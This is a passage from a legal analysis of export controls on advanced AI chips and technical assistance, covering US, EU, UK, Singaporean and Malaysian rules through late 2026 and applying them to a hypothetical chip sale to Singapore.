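General Prohibition Ten, the last and broadest of the EAR's ten general prohibitions, bars anyone from dealing with an item subject to the EAR while knowing that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. Dealing includes selling, buying, financing, storing, using, transporting and servicing the item. A bank, warehouse operator or repair shop can therefore break the rule without having taken part in the original export. If a warehouse operator in Dubai learns that servers it is storing left the United States without a required licence, it needs permission from BIS even to send them to their owner.

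On 13 May 2025 BIS applied this prohibition to chips that a Chinese company had designed. Its guidance named three of Huawei's Ascend AI processors, the 910B, 910C and 910D. The reasoning had several steps:

- The chips meet the technical description in entry 3A090.
- They were probably designed with American software or made with American equipment, which brings them under US law through the foreign direct product rules.
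- Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019, so supplying it with such chips required a licence.
- BIS had granted no licence, so a violation had probably occurred before the chips reached any customer.

Someone in Brazil who buys an Ascend server from Huawei, or repairs one, therefore risks breaking American law, even though the buyer, the seller and the chip's designer are all foreign. The guidance applies the same presumption to any other chip that meets the 3A090 description and comes from a company that is based in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose parent is. A company can try to rebut the presumption by showing that the chip was made lawfully, but a customer will rarely have the factory's records. BIS made one exception, saying it did not intend to pursue people who obtain a chip only to test its performance.

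Knowledge must still be proved, but the guidance makes ignorance hard to plead, because a buyer who has read it knows they are expected to consider the chip's history. BIS first announced that using the chips anywhere in the world broke US export controls. It then changed the announcement to a warning about the risks of using them, but the underlying guidance stayed the same.

China's commerce ministry replied that anyone who helped to carry out the American measures could be breaking Chinese law, so a data-centre company with business in both countries may be unable to comply with both sets of rules. Malaysia came under this pressure within a week. On 19 May a deputy minister announced that a national AI project would run on Ascend chips, then withdrew the remarks the next day. The guidance seems to have most effect in countries like Malaysia, where buyers can choose between suppliers and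 have something to lose. BIS has little means of enforcing it in China, where most Ascend chips are.

### Singapore and Malaysia

Both countries have laws on intermediaries that are, on paper, broader in some ways than the EU's. Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act, in force since 2003, covers exports, transhipment (moving goods from one ship or aircraft to another), transit and brokering. Exporters of listed items need a permit, while brokers need authorisation only for items on a narrower list. Many listed goods can pass through Singapore without a permit if they stay in a free trade zone and leave promptly.

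The Act's catch-all also covers unlisted items, including those in transit and those that a broker handles. It applies if officials have notified the trader that the goods are intended or likely to be used for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the missiles to deliver them, or if the trader knows this or has reasonable grounds to suspect it. Singapore therefore applies a suspicion test to brokers of unlisted goods, whereas the EU does not control such brokering by default.

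But the catch-all covers only weapons of mass destruction, so it does not apply when a Singaporean company sends unlisted equipment to a commercial AI laboratory in China, or even to a maker of ordinary artillery. In February 2025 the minister Tan See Leng told parliament that Singapore enforces multilaterally agreed controls but has no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral ones. The government does "not condone" firms that use their association with Singapore to evade other countries' laws, according to a statement in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026). This warning does not create an offence.

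Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act 2010 requires permits for the export, transhipment and transit of listed items, and brokers of these items must register with the authorities. Section 12, the catch-all, requires anyone who knows or has reasonable grounds to suspect that an unlisted item will support weapons of mass destruction to notify the authorities at least 30 days before sending it.

On 14 July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry announced, under Section 12, that every export, transhipment or transit of high-performance AI chips of US origin would need a permit, with immediate effect. It also said it was considering whether to add the chips to the country's control list. The legal basis for the permit requirement looks strained, because Section 12 depends on what a trader knows or suspects about weapons, while the announcement covered all such chips, whatever their use. Listing the chips would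 provide a firmer basis, since the requirement would then apply regardless of what a trader knew or suspected.

The rule also covers only chips that leave Malaysia or pass through it, so it does not require a company to report chips that it brings into the country and keeps there. Officials need to know which chips arrived to tell whether any have left illegally. In December 2026, more than a year after the permit rule began, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that officials could not enforce American restrictions because they did not know who was importing the chips, and that Malaysia had asked Washington for a list, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

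### The five-country licence requirement

By then the United States had decided not to depend on the hubs' own laws. On 19 November 2026 it began requiring a licence to send advanced chips, and related software and technology, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand. The requirement covers exports, reexports and transfers within each country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) introduced it, along with a separate control on data centres that serve Chinese companies. The rule is in force, but the bureau is taking public comments until 19 January 2027.

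Chinese-owned buyers in these countries already needed a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, restated that since November 2023 the requirement has applied to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the company is located. To apply that rule, a seller has to find out who ultimately owns its customer, which front companies are set up to hide. Under the five-country rule, the seller can start with the customer's address, and even a locally owned cloud company in Johor that no one suspects of wrongdoing now needs a licence.

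The licence requirement excludes companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. For example, an American cloud company's data centre in Malaysia can receive chips without this licence if the sender meets the reporting requirements, while a Malaysian competitor has to wait for BIS to approve the same chips.

There is a reasonable enforcement argument for the exclusion, since BIS can more easily demand records from an American parent company and punish it. But a company's nationality is a poor guide to who uses its data centres, because American cloud companies also rent to foreign customers. The separate data-centre control is meant to deal with those customers. The exclusion puts local companies at a disadvantage and gives American firms a commercial reason to support the rule.

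BIS says it chose the five because they present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The evidence is clearest for Southeast Asia. In the same month, BIS put Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company, and six affiliates on the Entity List over suspected diversion of Nvidia hardware to China. The region also has a great deal of computing capacity that could be diverted. Malaysia alone has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Brazil is a less obvious choice, and BIS does not explain its inclusion separately in the rule's summary.

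Singapore objects that the rule applies to whole countries rather than to individual businesses. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, asked for "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). BIS can in principle provide this by licensing honest applicants, but a cloud company that has promised a customer a working cluster by March may lose the contract while it waits for approval. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, warned that the crackdown could end the region's data-centre boom.

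Kevin Chen of RSIS, a Singapore research school, argues in *Forget tariffs. New US chip rules are the bigger concern* (2026) that Washington is increasingly willing to act alone on high-end chips, even at the expense of allies and partners. This matters because American officials need local customs officers to inspect warehouses and trace shipments.

Diverters can also move to countries outside the five, such as the Philippines. A front company can register in Manila as easily as in Kuala Lumpur. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser, and BIS has said that countries which tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter licensing. But adding a country does not recover chips that have already gone missing, so naming hubs one at a time will probably slow diversion rather than stop it. It still seems better than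 relying on ownership checks alone, as long as BIS can process honest applications quickly.

Malaysia has cooperated in part. It told the operators of its 117 approved data-centre projects not to host the blacklisted Megaspeed companies, lease capacity to them or do other business with them. It also asked Washington to clarify the licensing rules and how they treat data-centre services to third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepts American conditions on where US companies may send the chips they make in Malaysia, but rejects any condition that would stop Chinese companies from investing there and producing chips for their own markets.

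The licence requirement may eventually produce an answer to Johari's question. Applicants have to identify buyers, and senders that use the exclusion have to file reports, so BIS should soon have a much better record of who receives chips in Malaysia. The US government decides whether to share that record with Malaysian customs officers.

### The Dutch broker and the Malaysian port

The Dutch broker in the Singapore deal is arranging a sale between two countries outside the EU, so Article 6 applies to the 1,000 H100s. But on the known facts the broker does not need an authorisation, for the same reasons that a Dutch supplier of the cluster software probably would not need one under Article 4. Knowledge of a weapons project, or a letter from the Dutch authority, would change that. Article 6 does not cover the unlisted cluster software unless Dutch law extends the control to it.

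The broker's phone call from Rotterdam can be lawful in the Netherlands and still violate American law. The chips are subject to the EAR, and the seller is reexporting them to Singapore. Unless the cloud company has an American ultimate parent, the seller has needed a licence since 19 November 2026, apart from a 30-day allowance for some shipments already on their way. If the cloud company has a Chinese parent, the requirement took effect three years earlier. The broker can be liable without being the reexporter, because the EAR forbid anyone to aid a violation. A broker who knows that the seller has no licence and closes the deal anyway also risks breaching General Prohibition Ten.

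US law treats the shipment as going to Singapore, so the stop at the Malaysian port does not require a second US licence. Malaysia's own rule applies to goods in transit, so whoever is responsible for the shipment should have a Malaysian permit. The ministry clearly meant "of US origin" to include Nvidia's products, so a shipper with 1,000 of them would be unwise to rely on the argument that chips made in Taiwan fall outside the rule.

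Now suppose the containers are unloaded in Malaysia and the chips are driven to a data centre in Johor. Under American law this is an unlicensed diversion to Malaysia, and a carrier or warehouse that knows about it must stop handling the goods. The Malaysian permit rule does not apply, because it covers only chips that leave or pass through the country.

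## When does giving technical help require a licence?

In the Singapore deal, the cloud company is paying for the British engineer's skill, and the engineer ships nothing. The company may badly need that skill, because 1,000 chips that can't work together are no use for training a large model. Export controls grew out of customs law, which deals with goods crossing a border, and they were late to cover this kind of help. The EU's dual-use regulation did not cover technical assistance until 2021. *The new EU dual-use regulation enters into force*, a summary by the law firm Hughes Hubbard, counts this among the main changes.

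### Technology, deemed exports and services

People often use "technology transfer" for three activities that the law treats separately: sending controlled technology abroad, showing it to a foreigner inside the country, and helping someone without passing on anything controlled.

In export law, technology means the information needed to develop, make or use an item. If a Dutch company emails the unpublished design of a listed radar chip to Shanghai, it has exported technology and needs an authorisation, whatever the recipient plans to do with it. Describing the design over the telephone also counts as an export under the EU regulation.

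American law goes further and covers conversations inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there, the law treats the release as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. Release includes letting someone inspect equipment or read a document in a way that reveals the technology. BIS determines the person's country by their most recent citizenship or permanent residency, and does not count American green card holders as foreign. In October 2023 it left deemed exports out of its licence requirements for advanced-chip technology, so American chip companies did not need licences under those requirements for the Chinese engineers on their design teams.

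The EU has no deemed-export rule. It treats help given to a visitor as technical assistance, and whether the control applies depends on where the visitor lives. It covers an engineer from Shanghai who spends a month in Delft, but not a Chinese citizen who has settled there. The control also applies only when the help is linked to a dangerous use. A Dutch company can therefore show the visiting engineer a listed design in a meeting room without an authorisation, unless it knows of such a use or the government has told it of one. However, it needs an authorisation to e-mail the same design to Shanghai the next day. A visitor who carries the file home becomes the exporter, and is much harder to catch.

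An engineer can also help a customer without transferring anything controlled, for instance by adjusting its cluster using public manuals. BIS's traditional definition of an export excludes much of this work. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), another law firm's alert, recalls BIS's position that letting foreigners use software on an American server is not an export if they receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. Governments have written separate rules for services, but most of these rules apply only when the help serves a weapons programme or something close to one.

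### Article 8 of the EU regulation

EU law defines technical assistance as any technical support related to repair, development, manufacture, assembly, testing or maintenance, "or any other technical service" (Official Journal of the European Union, 2021). This includes training, advice and passing on working skills, in person or online. Almost any paid engineering work would probably fall within this definition.

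The definition of a provider is nearly as wide. It covers anyone who gives help from the EU to a place outside it. It also covers people and companies resident in a member state when they give help abroad or to a visitor from outside the EU. A Spanish citizen who lives in Singapore and works there for a local company is not a provider, because help given abroad is covered only if the person giving it is resident in the EU, whatever their citizenship.

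Article 8 requires authorisation for technical help only if the help relates to items listed in Annex I and the provider either knows of one of the three uses in Article 4 or has been told of one by the authority. The same conditions apply to brokers. A Dutch engineer who repairs listed AI servers for an online shop in Shanghai needs no authorisation, although the company that sent the servers from Rotterdam needed one.

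Even when a dangerous use is involved, Article 8 exempts several kinds of help:

- help given in, or to residents of, a short list of close partners, including the United States, Britain and Japan but not Singapore;
- information in the public domain, and basic scientific research;
- certain work for member states' own authorities and armed forces;
- the minimum needed to install, operate, check or repair an item that already has an export authorisation.

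A technical exemption also applies to some missile-related purposes. The installation exemption matters most in ordinary trade because a manufacturer licensed to export a machine does not need a second licence for the technician who sets it up. It covers only the minimum help needed for installation, so it would not extend to doubling the machine's output or teaching the customer to build a second one.

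Member states can extend the rule to unlisted items, but few have. *Information on measures adopted by Member States* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, lists Ireland, Croatia, Italy, Hungary, the Netherlands, Sweden and the Belgian region of Flanders. By comparison, fifteen states, including the Netherlands, have extended the rules on brokering, or arranging sales, to unlisted items.

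The Dutch version also differs from the others in that it prohibits technical assistance for weapons of mass destruction and the missiles that carry them, and its wording does not depend on an official letter. The other five states and Flanders require an authorisation once the authority has told the provider about any of the three uses. A country marked "no" in the compilation may still have a rule of its own. Germany has not used the Article 8 option, but its foreign trade ordinance has controlled help with weapons of mass destruction for years.

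An authorisation for technical assistance must name the end-user and their exact location. Both are easy to identify for a repair to one machine in one factory, but when a cloud company rents out a cluster it owns, the regulation does not make clear whether the end-user is the company or its tenant.

### What US persons may not support

The American rule, section 744.6 of the EAR, applies to "US persons" rather than to items. A US person is an American citizen or permanent resident anywhere in the world, a company organised under American law (including its foreign branches), or anyone physically in the United States, such as a French engineer on holiday in Florida.

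The eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, from the government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations, gives the section as it stood on 13 August 2026. Without a licence, no US person may support:

- nuclear explosive devices, except in a listed group of countries;
- missiles in a group of countries that includes China;
- chemical or biological weapons anywhere;
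- whole plants for making certain ingredients of chemical weapons, outside a group of partner countries;
- military-intelligence uses or users in China, Russia and several other countries.

"Support" includes shipping or transferring an item that is not itself subject to the EAR, such as a purely foreign machine, when the person knows that one of these programmes will use it. It also includes facilitating such a shipment. The broadest part of the definition covers any contract, service or employment that the person knows "may assist or benefit" one of the listed end uses. Its examples include financing, freight forwarding, storing goods and negotiating.

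The words "may assist" cover a wide range of help, but the helper must also "know" what they are supporting. An accountant who keeps the books of a Chinese military-intelligence institute supports it, even if the accounts have nothing to do with spying. But the accountant breaks the rule only if they know, or have reason to think it highly probable, that the institute does military intelligence. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Don't forget expansion under US export controls of restrictions on US persons* explains that BIS spelled out what counts as support only in March 2021, when it also added military intelligence to the existing prohibitions.

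The list does not include ordinary military users. An American who helps the Chinese army improve a scheduling model for its supply trucks may not need a licence under section 744.6, as long as military intelligence is not involved. Help with weapons themselves can fall under separate State Department rules. In December 2022, Congress gave BIS wider powers over support for foreign military, security and intelligence services. In July 2024, BIS proposed using those powers, but the August 2026 text does not contain the change.

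Section 744.6 does not list commercial AI laboratories either. The Entity List restricts supplies of goods, software and technology, so it generally does not cover advice that transfers none of these. An American researcher can therefore take a job at an ordinary AI company in Beijing without a licence under section 744.6, unless the researcher knows that the company is training a model for military intelligence. BIS confirmed this exception in its May 2025 statement on AI training.

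### October 2022 and the chip plants

BIS used section 744.6 much more aggressively in October 2022. It published a rule informing all US persons that certain work for advanced chip plants in China needed a licence, instead of sending is-informed letters to single companies. The restrictions took effect on 12 October, five days after BIS announced them.

They were aimed at equipment that other American rules did not reach. Some foreign machines contain too little American technology to be subject to the EAR, so BIS could not control the machine. It could control the American who delivered or repaired it. In their current form the restrictions cover three groups of items that are outside the EAR:

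| Items | When a US person needs a licence |
|---|---|
| Any item at all | It will help develop or make chips at a plant where a company from a D:5 country or Macau produces advanced chips |
| Items that match the control list's semiconductor entries | The company's plant makes chips, but the person does not know whether they are advanced |
| Specified chip-making machines, with related software and technology | The items go to a D:5 country or Macau, whoever the user is |

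In the 2022 rule, "advanced" meant processors made at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, DRAM memory at 18 nanometres or below, and flash memory with at least 128 layers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had to stretch its legal authority somewhat to cover work at advanced chip plants. The 2018 Export Control Reform Act directs the president to control Americans' activities connected with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles, foreign maritime nuclear projects and foreign military intelligence, according to BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021). That list does not include making chips, so BIS said that work at these plants "could involve" support for weapons of mass destruction, reasoning that advanced chips go into supercomputers, which help to design nuclear weapons. The same argument would cover many civilian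 industries, including makers of data-centre cooling systems.

Companies reacted immediately. On 12 October the Dutch equipment maker ASML told its American staff, including green-card holders and foreigners living in the United States, to stop serving all customers in China until it had worked out which plants the rule covered. The Wall Street Journal reported that the American suppliers KLA and Lam Research were pulling engineers out of the Wuhan plant of Yangtze Memory, China's leading flash-memory maker. The engineers had been installing and maintaining machines, work the plant's own staff could not easily take over.

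Suppliers also expected large losses. Lam Research told investors that the October rules would cost it between $2 billion and $2.5 billion of revenue in 2023. Applied Materials estimated a loss of about $400 million, plus or minus $150 million, in a quarter that had less than three weeks left. Both estimates cover the whole October package, including its restrictions on equipment, so we can't tell from them how much of the loss came from the restrictions on people.

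The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 listed Chinese chip companies. Many were engineers born in China who had built careers in Silicon Valley before returning. Under section 744.6, they had to choose between resigning, moving to unrestricted work and giving up their American citizenship. The equipment maker AMEC listed its founder, Gerald Yin, as an American citizen in earlier reports and as a Chinese citizen in its report for 2024. Once someone has renounced American citizenship and lives in Shanghai, section 744.6 no longer applies to them, so the rule disrupts a company temporarily but cannot permanently stop its best people from working there.

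BIS later narrowed the restrictions. In guidance on 28 October 2022, it explained that they were meant for people who authorise shipments, deliver the items or service them, and its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) wrote this into the regulations. Clerical staff who book freight or prepare invoices do not need a licence. Nor do individual Americans who work for companies headquartered in the United States or a group of partner countries, unless owners from a D:5 country or Macau hold a majority stake. This exclusion covers ASML's American engineers but not AMEC's, which seems sensible because the Dutch government can control what ASML does in China, while no friendly government supervises AMEC.

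The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has never informed US persons that they need a licence to train or tune models for Chinese companies. Its new data-centre control, written in November 2026, again applies to exports and transfers of chips and related items, not to the services of the people who run them.

### British rules and universities

In Britain, Article 19 of *The Export Control Order 2008* (2008) covers technical assistance related to the supply, delivery, manufacture, maintenance or use of "anything", listed or not. Giving such help to a person or place outside the United Kingdom requires a licence if the government has said that the thing is or may be for weapons of mass destruction, or if the provider is aware that it is. The order also binds British citizens who do the work abroad.

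The EU's rule applies to help with listed items and covers some conventional military uses, while Britain's applies to help for a weapons programme, whether or not the items involved are listed. An engineer who fixes ordinary office software for a nerve gas plant is clearly covered by Britain's Article 19, but would be covered in the EU only in a country with its own rule for unlisted items. The wider military end-use control that Britain applied to China in 2022 covers goods, software and technology, so it does not require a licence for a service to the Chinese army if nothing crosses the border.

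Universities have to apply these rules to work that does not look like trade. British guidance in *Supplementary WMD end use controls* distinguishes transfers of technology, which can happen by e-mail, on a video call or face to face, from technical assistance such as assembly, maintenance and repair. A supervisor who talks a foreign partner through a piece of equipment may do both. The University of Cambridge's *End Use Controls* tells researchers that any item, software or technology can need a licence if they know or suspect that it may be used for WMD. This test is stricter than the awareness test in Article 19, but it is sensible advice for someone who is unlikely to know whether a project counts as exporting or technical assistance.

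Britain has no general deemed-export rule. It relies partly on immigration control, requiring many foreign students and researchers in sensitive subjects to get clearance under the Academic Technology Approval Scheme before they can get a visa. Officials therefore vet the person once, while an American university may have to consider each piece of controlled technology that the person sees.

### Four kinds of AI work

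Installing a cluster is the easiest case to classify. H100s are in Annex I, so an engineer covered by Article 8 is giving help related to listed items, and only the intended use still has to be established. Section 744.6 and the British order do not depend on the chips being listed. Under both, the engineer needs a licence if the cluster is for designing nuclear weapons, but not if it is for an online shop. If the user were a military-intelligence user in China, section 744.6 would apply but the British order would not.

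In the EU, it is less clear whether help with tuning training software needs a licence. The software that splits a training run across chips is unlisted, but the engineer may spend weeks making it run faster on listed H100s. A prosecutor could argue that this help relates to the chips, while the engineer could answer that it relates to the software, which Article 8 does not cover by default. The prosecutor's reading seems stronger where the work depends closely on the hardware, such as rewriting the low-level routines that run on an H100, and weaker where the engineer only changes how quickly the model learns. If the engineer also sends the customer unpublished code, that is an export of software and needs separate analysis.

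A consultant who advises on model design, for example by recommending a different number of layers, is not helping with any Annex I item, so Article 8 applies only where a member state has extended it, and normally only after an official letter. In the United States and Britain, the same advice needs a licence if the consultant knows that the model is for a nuclear weapons programme. The American and British approach works better here, because good design advice can save a laboratory more computing time than a few extra servers would provide.

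Publishing a paper almost never needs a licence, even if a weapons laboratory later reads it. Article 8 exempts information in the public domain, and the EAR generally do not apply to published information. Section 744.6 also excludes published information and the results of fundamental research from the October 2022 chip restrictions, but this exclusion does not limit the older prohibitions on supporting weapons and military intelligence. An American professor who posts a paper for everyone is not performing a service for a Chinese intelligence institute, but one who spends a summer there helping its staff is, even if the team publishes every result.

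### Do the rules chill research?

Researchers and companies complain that rules on technical help discourage lawful work. A scientist who is unsure whether a video call needs a licence can avoid the question by not making the call. This effect is hard to measure because nobody records the collaborations that never started.

The exemptions address part of this complaint, and the American one covers more AI research than the European one. In the United States, fundamental research means research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results the researchers ordinarily publish and have not agreed to keep restricted. A project to make training 20% cheaper qualifies if the team is free to publish. The EU exempts *basic* research, defined as work that seeks new knowledge of fundamental principles and is not mainly directed at a practical aim. The same project might fail that test and would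 then have to rely on the public-domain exemption, which does not cover unpublished results that the team discusses during the project.

But a researcher needs an exemption only if the rule applies, and it does not apply to most AI research. For example, a European team working on image recognition with a civilian university in China is not helping with any of the three uses. Advice to universities can make the rule sound stricter than it is. The University of Liège's *List of potential situations triggering (or not) controls on technical assistance* says that Article 8 requires an authorisation or notification when a visiting researcher works with listed items in an EU laboratory and helps a home laboratory by videoconference. The article itself requires one only if the visitor knows of a dangerous use or the authority has told them of one.

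The best evidence of a chilling effect comes from industry. ASML's blanket stop went well beyond the plants that the rule covered, and BIS did not publish its guidance until 16 days after the restrictions took effect. This disrupted lawful business, and BIS could have avoided much of the disruption by publishing the guidance with the rule. But the disruption lasted only weeks and resulted from an unusually broad and sudden measure, so it is weak evidence that the permanent rules on weapons and military intelligence discourage ordinary AI research.

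Exempting all research services would create a bigger problem. A military-intelligence institute could hire American specialists for any project that ended in a paper, and the paper would contain only part of what the institute's staff had learned from them. It makes more sense to keep the knowledge test and give researchers a quick, binding answer when they are unsure, as Germany does for exporters with its *Nullbescheid*.

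### The British engineer in Singapore

On the known facts, the engineer does not need a British licence. The cluster will train models for a Shanghai laboratory, and nothing suggests that the models are for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. If the government sends a letter warning of such a use, or the engineer learns of one while setting up the laboratory's jobs, they must stop until they have a licence. The same rules apply whether the engineer flies to Singapore or works remotely from Bristol. Any listed technology on the engineer's laptop is a separate export from Britain.

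EU law does not apply to the installation merely because the broker is Dutch. If the engineer lived in Rotterdam, it would apply, and Article 8 would cover the installation because the chips are listed. Even then, the engineer would need no authorisation, for the same reason as the broker. If there were a dangerous use, the exemption for installing authorised items probably would not help, because these chips moved between two countries outside the EU and never had an EU export authorisation.

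The engineer is not a US person either, unless they also hold American citizenship or a green card, or are in the United States at the time. If they log in to fix the cluster while at a conference in San Francisco, section 744.6 applies to that session, but they need a licence only if they know of a link to the listed weapons or to military intelligence.

General Prohibition Ten is a more serious risk because it also covers foreigners who service the chips. If the engineer knows that the seller did not get a required licence for the sale to Singapore, installing the chips breaks American law even though the help itself is unrestricted. The engineer could remove much of that risk by asking the seller for the BIS licence before starting work.

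## When do US catch-all rules apply to chips used to train AI models?

An American supplier needs a licence to send an H100 to Shanghai, whatever the buyer plans to do with it, because the chip is on the control list. Until November 2026, it could in practice send the same chip to a locally owned data centre in Malaysia without a licence, even if the data centre's largest tenant was a Chinese AI laboratory. Only the catch-all controls in part 744 of the EAR could stop that sale, and the most relevant of these depend on what the laboratory's model is for.

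BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (13 May 2025) explains when training an AI model can trigger catch-all controls.

### Three activities and one condition

BIS lists three activities that may require a licence:

- **Supplying chips.** A company exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips or servers to anyone, such as a foreign data-centre company, knowing that the recipient will use them to train AI models for a party with its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau.
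- **Changing the use or user of chips already delivered.** For example, a Malaysian data centre buys servers for a local bank and later turns them over to training for a developer in Beijing.
- **Support by US persons.** An American provides support, in the wide sense that section 744.6 gives the word, knowing that it may assist such training.

BIS states in its introduction to the list that all three require a licence only when there is knowledge that the model will serve a weapons-of-mass-destruction (WMD) or military-intelligence use or user. Military-intelligence users are the intelligence and reconnaissance organisations of the armed forces. As with the rule on US persons, work for ordinary military units does not meet this condition.

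The three activities concern only training, the stage at which a developer feeds data into a model to improve it. Selling chips to run a finished model can also require a licence. The underlying rule, BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, covers any item subject to the EAR, so a supplier needs a licence to sell a Chinese military-intelligence unit servers to run a model that someone else trained.

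### Does all training for Chinese companies need a licence?

A reader who skips the statement's introductory sentence could easily think that knowledge that the training is for a party in China or another D:5 country is enough to trigger the controls. The introductory sentence contains the condition about weapons or intelligence, and the descriptions of the three activities don't repeat it. The law firm Crowell & Moring left this condition out of its opening summary of the statement but included it further down. An article in the National Law Review described the statement as announcing "new end-use controls".

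The better reading is that the condition about weapons and military intelligence still applies. A policy statement explains regulations and cannot add a licence requirement that they do not contain, and section 744.22 requires knowledge that an item is intended for a military-intelligence use. Arnold & Porter's *Rescind and Replace* (2025), another law firm's analysis, also treats a violation as depending on that knowledge. BIS's later conduct supports this reading too. In November 2026 it wrote a separate rule for data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It would hardly have needed that rule if all training for those companies already required a licence. But BIS may not accept this argument, because Morrison Foerster note that the new rule contains "contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier arrangements.

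Knowledge under the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, and Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* (2025) predicts that BIS will bring cases on that basis. BIS has told the industry that access to advanced chips for training has the "potential" to enable weapons and intelligence uses. Potential is much less than a high probability, so the warning doesn't establish knowledge in any particular case. But a company that has read it will find it harder to explain why it ignored other evidence.

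BIS also reserved the power to put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that "could support" these uses on behalf of Chinese parties, whether or not the companies knew of the uses or broke any rule. A Malaysian data-centre operator that honestly believed its tenant was harmless would have a defence against a fine, but it could still lose access to Nvidia's products. Crowell & Moring compare this threat to a secondary sanction, which penalises foreigners for dealings outside the sanctioning country's jurisdiction.

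### One model, many users

The purpose test works reasonably well for a pump, because an exporter can ask which factory will install it and what that factory makes, and the pump usually stays there. A general-purpose language model can translate, write software and summarise documents for an online shop or an intelligence agency, and its developer trains it the same way for both. Even a supplier that could inspect the training code and data might learn nothing about who will use the model.

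Section 744.22 is harder to apply here because it depends on what the exporter knows at the time of the export. Suppose a laboratory buys servers in January, finishes its model in September and signs its first contract with a military-intelligence bureau two years later. If nobody planned that contract in January, the supplier did not need a licence, and by the time of the contract the laboratory can quickly copy the model to the bureau. BIS's second activity covers chips that change use, but in this case the model's use has changed, and the chips may have been switched to other work long before.

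Sometimes the developer doesn't know its users either. DeepSeek and Alibaba let anyone download the weights of many of their models, so a military unit can adopt one without signing anything. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had also built an intelligence tool on Llama, which the American company Meta had trained and released. If the chance of such use were enough to establish knowledge, a supplier would have it for almost any openly released model.

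The regulation does cover planned mixed use, because it applies to items intended "entirely or in part" for military intelligence. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a laboratory's new model will also serve an intelligence bureau, even if the laboratory has a thousand civilian customers and only one contract with the bureau. The rule misses uses that emerge later, which may be more common with general-purpose models.

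### Warning signs and checks

On the same day, BIS published *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which lists 11 new red flags and seven recommended checks to help suppliers find out what their customers are doing.

The first two red flags are a customer that received no advanced chips before October 2022 and a customer that did but has received significantly more since. Together they cover nearly every growing AI company in the world, so a supplier that turned customers away for either flag alone would lose most of them. The flags are this broad because the boom in demand began with ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

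Most of the others are more useful. They include:

- a delivery address that is a home, a law office, a virtual office or a freight company;
- a company with almost no presence online, or with English and Chinese websites that don't match;
- an unknown installation address, or a customer that will not disclose its headquarters or ultimate parent;
- an address shared with, or close to, that of a company on a US restricted-party list;
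- a data centre that cannot confirm it has enough power, cooling and floor space for the chips;
- a cloud company that cannot confirm that its users do not have their headquarters in China.

The power check is probably the best of these, because a front company can write a convincing end-use statement more easily than it can build a substation. If the owner of a warehouse with one megawatt of power orders 5,000 H100s, most of the chips must be going somewhere else, because the warehouse can't power them.

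BIS also recommends extra scrutiny of data centres that can run more than 10 megawatts of advanced servers. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 10 megawatts would run roughly 7,000 chips once cooling is included. The 10-megawatt threshold measures the computing capacity a site could offer a foreign customer, but not what the customer intends to use it for.

Other checks cover the customer's date of incorporation, ownership and line of business. BIS encourages suppliers to get written certificates about the end user and end use, and to visit the data centre or send an independent auditor. These steps are recommendations, but Crowell & Moring warn that BIS could treat a failure to update company policies as an aggravating factor in a later case.

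The guidance goes further than the licence requirement in one respect. BIS suggests that suppliers ask cloud companies to attest that they give no access to advanced chips for training models on behalf of Chinese-headquartered parties, whatever the models are for. A cloud company that trains a recommendation model for a Shanghai clothing shop cannot truthfully sign this, although the training is not for a prohibited purpose. The supplier then has to investigate or turn down the order, and turning it down is cheaper. BIS could have avoided this by asking about weapons and intelligence work in the attestation and about Chinese customers in a separate question.

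### The headquarters test

The 2023 licence requirement based on the location of a buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent applies whatever the buyer's purpose. A supplier needs a licence to provide a server in Kuala Lumpur to an ordinary online retailer headquartered in Shanghai, just as it would for a missile laboratory based there.

| | Purpose test | Headquarters test |
|---|---|---|
| What the seller asks | Will the model serve WMD or military intelligence? | Where are the customer's headquarters and ultimate parent? |
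| Items | Any item subject to the EAR | Advanced chips and computers containing them |
| Civilian model, Chinese-owned buyer | No licence | Licence |
| Military-intelligence model, buyer with no Chinese parent | Licence, if the seller knows | No licence |

The headquarters test is easier to apply, but it covers a lot of harmless business, and a Chinese company can avoid it by renting chips.

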